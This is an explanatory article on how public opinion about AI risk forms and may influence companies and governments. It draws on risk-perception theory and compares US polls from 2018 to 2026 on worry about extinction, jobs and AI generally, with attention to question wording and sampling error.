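# Public opinion about AI risk and its effect on companies and regulation

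## How can public opinion about AI risk affect companies and governments?

Public opinion about AI risk means what people outside the field believe about the dangers of artificial intelligence and how much they care about them. It was a niche subject until November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and many people began using AI directly. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which many leading researchers and heads of AI companies signed. By then, other people were worrying about their jobs, fake videos, or what chatbots might tell their children.

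Public opinion about AI risk can affect companies because they need customers, staff, investors and neighbors willing to live beside a data center. It can affect governments because politicians need votes. But a company can still sell to people who distrust it, and a legislature can ignore an opinion that most voters hold.

### What people worry about, and how much it matters to them

*Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For example, a father might worry that his daughter will grow up in a world run by machines that nobody can switch off. *Societal risk* is the risk of less extreme harm to society, such as job loss, misinformation, harm to children or higher electricity bills. A bookkeeper who expects software to take over her invoices next year may worry about this without having any view about extinction.

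The evidence on individuals goes against some critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. In three online experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed people different accounts of AI risk. The experiments had over 10,000 participants in the US and the UK, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities. Warnings about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislatures and research funders might still lose focus, a possibility that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds the distraction claim largely unsupported for these institutions too.

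An attitude is what someone thinks about an issue. *Salience* is how important they consider it compared with other issues. A man who tells a pollster that the government should test AI models before their release has an attitude; if he then votes entirely on grocery prices, AI has low salience for him. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, made the difference precise with a standard model of voting. In its simplest form, and leaving out random error, voter $i$'s support for a politician is

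$$U_i = a + B\sum_j b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|$$

where $S_{ij}$ is what the voter wants on issue $j$, $Q_j$ is where the politician stands, and $B$ is negative, so that disagreement costs support. The weights $b_{ij}$ add up to 1 for each voter, and they are what importance means here. Suppose a voter puts a weight of 0.30 on the economy and 0.02 on AI. A candidate could be ten times further from her on AI than on the economy and still lose less of her support over AI.

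Surveys often try to measure an issue's salience by asking people to name the country's "most important problem". Wlezien argues that this question confuses the weight a person gives an issue with the gap between what they want and what they have. It also lets people name only one problem, so if a war breaks out, AI can fall down the list even if nobody cares less about it than before.

Salience matters because, as Wlezien argues, people watch what politicians do on issues they find important, which gives politicians a reason to watch opinion on those issues. Politicians have more freedom on other issues. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that interest groups and institutions mostly decide low-salience issues, and that AI has been one of them. They write as campaigners who want to mobilize the public, but readers can accept their argument about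 salience without sharing their goals.

### How worry could turn into decisions

An accident can lead to a new law or a changed product in roughly the following steps. First, people change how risky they think AI is because of an event or a *narrative*, which is a shared account of what AI is, whom it threatens and who is to blame. Some of the resulting worry becomes salient and leads people to vote differently, complain, boycott a product, resign or pull out their money. Companies and officials then react to these actions, or act in advance because they expect them. Any of these steps can fail even if the others happen, so each needs its own evidence.

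To show that an event changed perceived risk, a researcher needs surveys from before and after it, with the same questions and comparable samples, or an experiment like the Zurich one. Having a survey from just before an unexpected event is mostly luck. In *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, McDaniels (1988) had surveyed a small sample just before the 1986 reactor accident and surveyed again just after. Dread of nuclear power rose, as expected, but people also felt they knew more about the risks and rated them as less severe, which is harder to reconcile with a simple rise in alarm.

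To show that worry about AI has become salient, researchers need to ask people repeatedly how AI compares with other issues. A survey that asks only about AI can't show this, however worried its respondents are. Effects on behavior are even harder to show, because people often say they will boycott something and then don't. Election results, sales, employee departures and investors' trades are useful evidence, but only with a comparison that separates worry about AI from party loyalty, price or ordinary job changes.

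Establishing the last step requires estimating what the company or government would have done without public pressure, because courts, insurers, rivals and the developers' own engineers also push for changes. The timing of a decision can help show what caused it, and internal documents are more helpful. Public influence is harder to detect when a company changes its policy to avoid a boycott, because the boycott never happens.

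For companies, it also matters whose opinion is at stake. *Reputation* is what outsiders in general think of a company. The polling firm GlobeScan, in *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets*, measures something close to reputation by asking people how well 21 types of company fulfill their responsibilities to society, with AI companies listed separately from technology companies. *Stakeholder trust* is the willingness of customers, employees, investors, neighbors or officials to rely on a company when they cannot check what it does. For example, a hospital shows this trust when it sends patient records to an AI developer whose servers it cannot inspect. A company can keep customers like this for years despite a poor reputation, or lose the few dozen researchers it most needs even though the public likes it.

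### Dread and the death toll

*Rating the Risks*, by the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, helps explain why people might fear a technology that has killed few of them. The researchers asked experts and three lay groups (students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club) to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that they seemed to equate risk with yearly deaths. Lay ratings followed deaths only moderately. The students' and League members' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

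Nuclear power, which both of those groups ranked first, shows how people judged risk. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year. People also saw the risk as involuntary, unfamiliar and uncontrollable. Slovic later summarized such qualities in two dimensions, dread and how new or unknown a hazard seems.

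AI should score high on both, at least as an existential risk. If Slovic is right, a developer will reassure few people by citing the low number of deaths so far. But the theory doesn't imply that people will fear everything called AI. Slovic (2012) observed in *The perception gap* that Americans fear nuclear power and nuclear waste far more than medical X-rays, though all involve radiation, and that acceptance of a risk depends partly on trust in the people managing it. Benefits also affect acceptance. Patients might likewise welcome an AI program that reads their scans but fear the next large model from the same company.

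Some evidence suggests that dread alone doesn't explain how people judge AI. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied Slovic's approach to 71 imagined uses and effects of AI, asking about benefits as well as risks. Academic AI experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, reports research in which perceived usefulness was more strongly associated with people's overall evaluations than fear of harm was. These are associations between ratings, and people who already like a technology may call it both useful and safe. Still, a theory built on nuclear power probably needs adjusting for a product that people use for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

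### Small accidents with large consequences

Slovic's ratings describe what people think about a hazard at one moment. Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why an accident that experts consider minor can wreck an industry. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the released radioactivity would probably kill no one, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide.

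In their account, news of a risk passes through "amplification stations" such as scientists, journalists, activists, public agencies and friends. Each filters and interprets the news, perhaps attaches a symbol to it, and passes it on. Heavy coverage, dramatic language and public disputes among experts can all make the risk seem larger. People then consider what the event is a sign of. A train crash that kills many people may change little because everyone thinks they understand trains, while a small accident at a reactor suggests that nobody is in control and that worse is coming.

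The damage can also spread to companies that weren't involved. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

Applied to AI, this suggests that a failure with few victims could have large effects if it makes developers seem not to understand their own systems. It could also hurt competitors who had hoped to profit from it. Public argument among experts about extinction should increase worry, even when half of those experts are reassuring. Kasperson and colleagues also listed resignations "in conscience" among the events that lead people to conclude that managers are hiding risks, so a safety researcher who quits in protest may harm a developer more than an unsuccessful product would.

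The framework also covers risks that get too little attention. Kasperson and colleagues put smoking, driving without seat belts and radon gas in homes in this group, and people might also neglect slow, familiar harms from AI. The framework's main weakness is that it can accommodate almost any reaction after the fact, from the uproar over Three Mile Island to the indifference to radon. Its inventors admitted that it could not yet predict which risks would provoke a strong public reaction. *Social amplification of risk*, a related study of 128 hazard events, is somewhat more encouraging. It found that amplification substantially shaped the social and economic damage and varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard. But Kasperson (2012) was still calling social amplification a conceptual framework 24 years later, in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*.

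### The public as a thermostat

So far the influence has run from events to the public. Government action also changes what the public wants. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, supposed that people rarely have an exact level of policy in mind but can tell whether they want more or less than they are getting. He wrote this as

$$\Delta R_t = \Delta P^*_t - \Delta P_t$$

where $P^*$ is the level of policy the public would like, $P$ is the level the government supplies, and $R$ is the demand for more. If the government supplies more and $P^*$ stays put, demand falls, much as a thermostat stops calling for heat once the room is warm.

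Wlezien tested the idea on US federal budgets and on surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much or too little. He measured demand as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". When Congress raised defense appropriations by 1 percent, that measure fell by about 2.7 points. For five social programs combined, it fell by only 0.18 points, and for crime, foreign aid and space exploration he found no reliable response. He attributed this to people taking in little information about policy in those areas. The news media seem to provide much of the information people do get. *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (Niskanen Center, 2022), by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, describes television and newspaper coverage as a good signal of where national policy is heading.

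For AI, the prediction is that a well-publicized law will reduce demand for further laws, and that repealing it will bring the demand back. Demand can fall even if people think AI is as dangerous as before, so a drop in support for "more regulation" doesn't necessarily mean people are less worried. Demand can also rise without any change in the law, for instance if a more capable model makes people want stricter rules.

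The thermostat model probably works less well for AI than for defense. The defense budget goes up or down each year, and the change is reported. AI policy consists of bills, agency orders, state laws and voluntary promises, and few voters could say whether it increased overall last year. The model also doesn't show that governments do what the public wants. Wlezien concluded that American policy only partly reflected public preferences.

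### Pressure without the government

People can push a company to change without waiting for a law. David Baron, an economist at Stanford, used the term "private politics" for conflicts that the parties settle without relying on legislation or courts. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) models an activist and a company competing for public support, citizens deciding whether to join a boycott, and the bargaining that ends it. An earlier paper, *Private Politics and Private Policy* (Baron, 2002), explains that people have a reason to act first because doing so reveals information to others and may lead them to join. If the activist and the company settle, the result is a "private policy", a rule for the company that no legislature passed.

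*Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) describes how activists who found some companies too costly to target or too hard to threaten turned to those companies' suppliers and distributors. This exposed many more businesses to pressure, and more of them began to regulate themselves to avoid becoming the next target.

This theory predicts that activists will put pressure on AI companies where a campaign takes few resources and the target has something to lose, which may not be where the danger is greatest. A developer with a famous consumer app is more exposed than one that sells only to other businesses, although activists can put pressure on the second kind by contacting its customers. The theory also implies that low salience is less of an obstacle than it is in elections, because a campaign can work with a few committed people if they include a company's own engineers or a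 large client.

### Opinion as a strategic variable

Economists would call public opinion a strategic variable for AI companies, because a company considers it when choosing what to do and its actions can change opinion in turn. A developer can respond to opinion, as when it withdraws a feature after parents complain. It can anticipate opinion by publishing safety rules before anyone campaigns for them. Or it can try to change opinion by advertising, by promoting a different narrative, or by making its products safer and letting people see the evidence. In a small example of how normal this thinking has become, Warwick, a communications consultant, advises organizations adopting AI to manage perception as well as the technical risks, while insisting that many of the risks are real (*Public Perception of AI is a Signal*).

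Politicians and campaigners can also try to change how much AI matters to voters without changing what voters think about it. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction because they expect those subjects to move AI up the public's list of priorities. A company that prefers weak regulation has an interest in keeping AI low on that list, because it doesn't need voters to agree with it if they vote based on other issues.

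## How do surveys measure worry about AI, and how much does the wording matter?

In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans told pollsters that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The following June, only 27 percent of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity go extinct. By September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who read only the headlines might think that the country calmed down over the winter and panicked over the summer. But most of the difference probably comes from the questions, which weren't the same. (All of these polls are American, and wording could matter more or less elsewhere.)

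### Five questions about the end of humanity

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone with very little worry could answer "somewhat concerned," because the systems don't exist yet, "could potentially" covers almost any possibility, and a threat to survival may not lead to extinction.

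Two weeks earlier, the polling firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico, using a graded scale of risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. These groups total 63 percent, or 37 percent without the moderate group. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reaches a majority only by including the moderate group, and it seems odd to call people who see a moderate risk terrified.

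The two lower figures from the opening come from questions about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, in the American magazine The Argument, reports the June result, which comes from the magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters. The October result comes from a survey by Yahoo and the polling company YouGov. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the survey's items, including "AI will destroy humanity", which 53 percent called somewhat or very likely.

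Twice as many people expect AI to destroy humanity as expect it to cause extinction, possibly because "destroy" is vaguer. Extinction means that nobody is left, but "destroying humanity" can also mean ruining society. Android Central's columnist wrote that he would have answered mostly as the majority did, and then described a society full of scams and fake content, which would not require killer robots.

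The Yahoo/YouGov respondents also called almost everything on the list likely. Sixty-one percent said it was likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. The two figures add up to 124, so at least 24 percent of the sample called both likely. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, but few people who had thought about the subject would expect both. Many respondents were probably using "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine that".

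In February and March 2026, YouGov asked more broadly whether people were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone. It was lower than Quinnipiac's, probably because many people didn't think of AI until a pollster named it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* describes a later survey that did name AI, in which 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned. When the question was about "a technology," the figures were 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans. The comparison is rough because the groups don't match exactly and the surveys were some months apart.

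| Survey | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | Oct. 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | Feb. 18–Mar. 1, 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
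| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | Sept. 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% at least significant |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept. 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The samples differ too, but this probably matters less. In a September 2025 poll for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63 percent of all adults and 66 percent of registered voters said AI could soon be used dangerously.

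Timing is harder to rule out. Landymore reports that just before the Politico poll, a researcher quit the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive called for AI development to slow down. Some people may well have become more worried that month. But the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated a question from March about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share expecting more harm hardly changed. The Politico answers also suggest that timing had little effect, since they were collected during the alarm and can still produce a figure of 37 percent.

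### Concern, likelihood and agreement

Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is, so findings that 73 percent of people are concerned and 27 percent call extinction likely could both be accurate. For example, a woman who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 2 percent could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because 2 percent is a lot when everyone might die. She could also tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely and Public First that the risk is very small. She would count as worried in the first poll and unworried in the other two without having changed her mind.

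Some pollsters instead read out a statement and ask whether people agree. *AI Toplines*, from the AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Eighty-four percent agreed with a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure that somebody addresses it. This doesn't show that 84 percent believed in a serious risk. The statement contains two claims, and someone who doubts the first may still agree because the second sounds prudent. People also tend to agree with survey statements, particularly on subjects they haven't thought much about.

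Answers can also depend on whether a survey asks about one danger or has people choose between two. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. These results are compatible, because people who worried about both dangers still had to pick one.

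Pollsters can also let people answer in their own words. *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), a survey by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, did this with half of its sample in June 2025. In the survey, 57 percent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Of those who did and got the follow-up question, 27 percent said the main reason was that AI was eroding human abilities and connections, 9 percent named AI taking over, and 8 percent named a lack of control over AI. The last two groups together make up about a tenth of all adults. The question asked for a main reason, so it misses people who fear a takeover but fear something else more. Still, the gap between a tenth and 73 percent suggests that existential risk worries many Americans when a pollster brings it up but is the main worry of rather few.

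Wording seems to matter less in questions about jobs. Gallup found in 2026 that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 71 percent expected fewer jobs over twenty years, even though Pew also offered "not sure" as an answer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities. These three results differ by at most 9 points, while those on human survival differ by up to 46. People know what losing a job means and may have settled views about it, so their answers depend less on the wording.

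### What happens when people can answer "both"

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares general attitudes to AI in five recent surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, chose only surveys that used a *probability sample*, which is drawn at random so that its error can be calculated. The pollsters also publish the full wording of their questions. In all five surveys, more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

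The size of the gap varied widely, partly because some pollsters offered a middle answer. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned, 37 percent chose the middle answer and 9 percent were more excited. Gallup also offered a middle answer and found the same 9 percent positive. In March, Quinnipiac asked about AI in daily life without offering a middle answer, and 55 percent expected more harm than good, while 34 percent expected more good than harm.

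So Pew and Quinnipiac found almost the same share of negative answers, but Quinnipiac's positive share was nearly four times as large. This is possibly because many people like some things about AI without liking it on balance, so they choose a middle answer if there is one, and many of them lean positive if there isn't. But the questions also differ in other ways, since Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, 18 percent expected AI's impact on the country to be positive, 39 percent negative, and 35 percent equally positive and negative. The middle answer there seems to have drawn people from both the positive and negative answers. To measure its effect properly, a pollster would have to offer the middle answer to only a random half of the sample.

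Pew's 9 percent leaves out the 37 percent in the middle, who are also excited about AI. Quinnipiac's March poll asked about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. At least 15 percent must have been both.

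The label on the middle answer probably matters too. AIPI put "totally neutral" between excited and concerned, and only 19 percent chose it. Somebody with strong but mixed feelings could truthfully choose Pew's middle answer but not AIPI's.

### Random samples, volunteers and the HarrisX poll

Roser left out every survey from an *opt-in panel*, whose members sign up to answer questions, often for payment. To show how such panels can mislead, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

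Most people ignore random invitations, though, which Pew mails to addresses picked from a Postal Service list. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 12 percent responded to the recruitment surveys, 74 percent of those whom Pew then invited joined the panel, 40 percent of those who joined were still active in June 2026, and 86 percent of the active members in the sample completed the survey. Multiplying these gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent. Pew corrects for this by weighting, or counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education, party and internet use. Weighting can't correct for differences that Pew doesn't measure. But nobody can join Pew's panel without an invitation, so unlike an opt-in panel, it doesn't fill up with people looking for paid surveys.

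A poll by the firm HarrisX found a majority in the opposite direction from Roser's five surveys. Of the 2,011 registered voters HarrisX interviewed in July 2026, 56 percent had a favorable view of AI and 36 percent had an unfavorable one, according to Barrab's *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* in the New York Post.

Neither the word "favorable" nor the choice of registered voters explains the gap on its own. The word may contribute, since a person can have a favorable view of AI as a tool and still worry about what it will do to the country. The YouGov survey on technology supports this idea. In it, 30 percent said AI had been good for their own lives and 26 percent said bad, but for society 29 percent said good and 43 percent said bad. However, Fox News also asked for favorable or unfavorable views in April 2026, in a survey of 1,001 randomly selected registered voters, and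 64 percent of independents and 61 percent of Democrats were unfavorable. The overall figure could have been as low as HarrisX's 36 percent only if hardly any Republicans were unfavorable.

Surveys that use opt-in panels can also produce pessimistic results. In a March poll for the Economist, YouGov (2026) asked members of its panel about AI's effects on society. Forty-seven percent expected mostly or entirely negative effects, 16 percent expected positive ones and 27 percent expected an equal mix.

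The remaining possible explanations are the particular people HarrisX reached and the questions they may have answered first. Seventy-two percent of them agreed that AI could help people spend less time on repetitive tasks. If that question came before the one about favorability, it would have reminded them of a benefit just before they rated AI overall. HarrisX's summary of the poll doesn't include the question order or exact wording, so this is a guess. Until another pollster repeats the result with a published questionnaire, it deserves much less weight than the five surveys that Roser compared.

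### Polls with a sponsor

Campaign groups and companies pay for polls to get numbers they can show journalists and legislators. The numbers can still be accurate, but sponsors can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicize.

The Demand Progress poll asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years and gave developing nuclear weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Because the question asked only what could happen, it would have been surprising if most people had said no. An AI company could get similarly easy agreement about a benefit by asking whether AI could save people time. HarrisX asked about this, though its summary names no sponsor and nothing in it shows that the industry paid. Most Americans would agree with both statements, but neither majority would show how people weigh the danger against the benefit.

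The alternatives that pollsters offer can matter even more than the examples. The AIPI poll described a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research showed that they would be safe. In that poll, 63 percent of respondents preferred the ban to no regulation of AI systems at all, but only 21 percent of the same respondents preferred it to "regulatory guardrails". Most of the 63 percent apparently wanted some regulation and chose the ban because it was the only kind offered.

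Other polls on stopping AI may also differ largely because they offered different choices. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for such limits. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted a pause when the alternative was to continue for the sake of the benefits. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, including slowing down, and 30 percent chose to stop until experts can evaluate safety. A campaigner could quote the first figure and a lobbyist the last, even if public opinion was much the same in both polls.

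Sponsored polls can still be useful when the sponsor publishes everything. AIPI released the 21 percent figure along with the 63 percent, although the lower one gives less support to a ban. On its neutral question about excitement and concern, 56 percent were concerned and 18 percent excited, close to what pollsters that don't advocate on AI have found.

### Did worry rise between 2025 and 2026?

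Two surveys with the same wording will still differ a little because they reach different people. Pew found that 50 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52 percent were in June 2026, but this increase doesn't necessarily mean that worry rose.

A survey's margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is approximately

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{d\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

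where $n$ is the number of respondents, $p$ is the share giving an answer and $d$ is the "design effect", which allows for the precision that a survey loses through weighting. Pollsters usually publish the margin for $p = 0.5$, where it is largest. The Annenberg survey, for example, had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, which gives about 3.5 points.

Pew interviewed 5,023 people in 2025, with a margin of 1.6 points, and 3,488 in 2026, with a margin of 1.8. The margin for the difference between two independent surveys is

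$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.4$$

The 2-point rise is within sampling error, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. If opinion hadn't changed, about one pair of surveys in ten would still differ by 2 points or more. Worry may have risen slightly, but these two results aren't enough to establish it. The figures are also rounded, so the actual difference between the two results could be anything from about 1 point to about 3.

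This test is probably a little too strict. Pew draws both samples from the same panel, so some people may have answered in both years, and changes are easier to detect when the same people answer twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did the calculation both ways for its two surveys in 2026, which shared 1,241 respondents. Between the surveys, the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +7.2. Among people who answered both, it rose by 3.4 points, with a narrower interval from −0.3 to +7.1. Both intervals include zero, so opinion may not have changed.

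The longer comparison is much clearer. The share of Pew's respondents who were more concerned than excited rose 15 points, from 37 percent in November 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99* (2022) gives a sample of 10,260 and a margin of error of 1.6 points for the 2021 survey. That margin is no smaller than in 2025, despite twice as many respondents, because the 2021 survey had a larger design effect. The margin for the difference is again 2.4 points, which gives an interval of 12.6 to 17.4 points, so chance in who answered can't explain the rise.

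A change in Pew's wording probably explains little of the rise in concern. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition that mentioned recognizing speech or pictures. Later surveys asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The old wording may have kept concern down, because programs that recognize pictures sound fairly harmless. But when Pew first used the new wording, in December 2022, concern was 38 percent, only 1 point higher than with the old wording. The new wording therefore had a small effect, unless a real fall in worry cancelled it out. Pew also used almost the same definition earlier in its June 2025 survey, in a question about how much people had heard about AI.

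## How has public worry about AI changed, and among whom?

In November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pew first asked Americans whether AI made them more concerned or more excited. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, had already surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI in June 2018. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who published the results in 2019, found that 41 percent supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it, while the rest were neutral or didn't know.

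Support may have been a little high because each respondent first saw five things that AI could already do, from a list that included blocking spam, translating languages and diagnosing skin cancer. But answers given before respondents saw that list also suggest that few people were alarmed. The survey had asked them how likely various global disasters were within ten years. In the Center for the Governance of AI's full results, 28 percent of respondents gave at least a 60 percent chance that AI would cause widespread harm. The share was 35 percent for the rapid spread of an infectious disease and more than 60 percent for large cyberattacks. Of the fifteen risks in the survey, only synthetic biology scored lower than AI.

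Even so, 82 percent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Most Americans apparently wanted caution about AI well before most were worried about it.

### The jump in 2023

The 2018 survey used different questions from Pew's and an opt-in panel, so the two can't be joined into one trend. Pew's own series is more useful for measuring change. These are the answers in Pew Research Center (2026) on how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel:

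| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| Dec. 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–Aug. 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| Aug. 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern has risen by 15 percentage points, 14 of them between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The December survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when concern was still close to its 2021 level. Since the summer of 2023, concern has stayed between 50 and 52 percent, even though AI has changed enormously in those three years.

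Most of the people who became concerned in 2023 probably had mixed feelings before, since the group with mixed feelings shrank by 10 points between those two surveys and the excited group by 5. These are net changes, so some people may have moved the other way. The excited group was already small. Roser points out that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one in 2026.

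### Where Gallup and Quinnipiac disagree with Pew

Someone who saw only Pew's table would conclude that worry jumped once and then stopped rising. Two other series make this less certain.

Every year Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40 percent answered "more harm" in 2023, 31 percent in 2025, and 39 percent in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked only twice whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. "More harm" rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. "More good" fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

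All three pollsters find far more pessimists than optimists, and none finds Americans clearly less worried now than when it started asking. They disagree about how worry changed in between. Between 2023 and 2025, Gallup's figure fell by 9 points while Pew's hardly changed. Over the following year, Gallup's rose by 8 points and Quinnipiac's by 11, while Pew's rose by 2, which is within sampling error.

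Pew's middle answer can't explain this, because Gallup offers one too. Worry may also have peaked in the spring of 2026, when Quinnipiac and Gallup were interviewing, and faded before Pew's survey in late June. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 percent in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February–March survey that year to 39 percent in its June–July survey, a difference that could easily be chance. A modest fall in worry is possible, but there is no good evidence of one.

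A more likely explanation is that worry deepened among people who were already concerned. Suppose that in 2025 a nurse was more concerned than excited about AI but thought it did as much good as harm. A year later she thinks it does more harm. Her answer to Gallup's survey would change, but her answer to Pew's would not, because Pew doesn't offer a stronger one. The reverse could have happened between 2023 and 2025, if people remained uneasy about AI but began to see more good in it. This is a guess, and testing it would require asking the same people both questions over several years.

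Given Gallup's dip, part of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise could be a return to an earlier level. Quinnipiac didn't ask its question about harm in 2023, but it did ask employed adults whether they were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. The share who were concerned was 24 percent in May 2023, 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026. The drop from 2023 to 2025 is too small to mean much, but the pattern resembles Gallup's.

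Even if general concern about AI has leveled off since 2023, pessimism about its effect on the labor market as a whole has grown in all three pollsters' surveys. The share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose by 7 points in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026, and by 6 points in Gallup's and 14 in Quinnipiac's between 2025 and 2026.

### Worry about extinction

None of these questions covers existential risk, but the 2018 survey did ask about extreme outcomes. It asked how "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, would affect humanity in the long run. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 34 percent expected harm and 26 percent expected benefits. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction, at a time when few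 Americans had ever talked to a chatbot. The median respondent gave a 54 percent chance that such machines would exist by 2028, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50 percent chance by 2061, under a somewhat stricter definition.

Another item in the same survey produced a much higher number. It described failures of critical AI systems that some people fear could kill 10 percent or more of all humans. Thirty-seven percent of respondents gave at least a 60 percent chance that this problem would affect large numbers of people in the US within ten years. Many may have been thinking of a blackout, since the description also mentioned power grids and hospital networks. They can't all have expected mass death, because only 28 percent thought widespread harm from AI was that likely.

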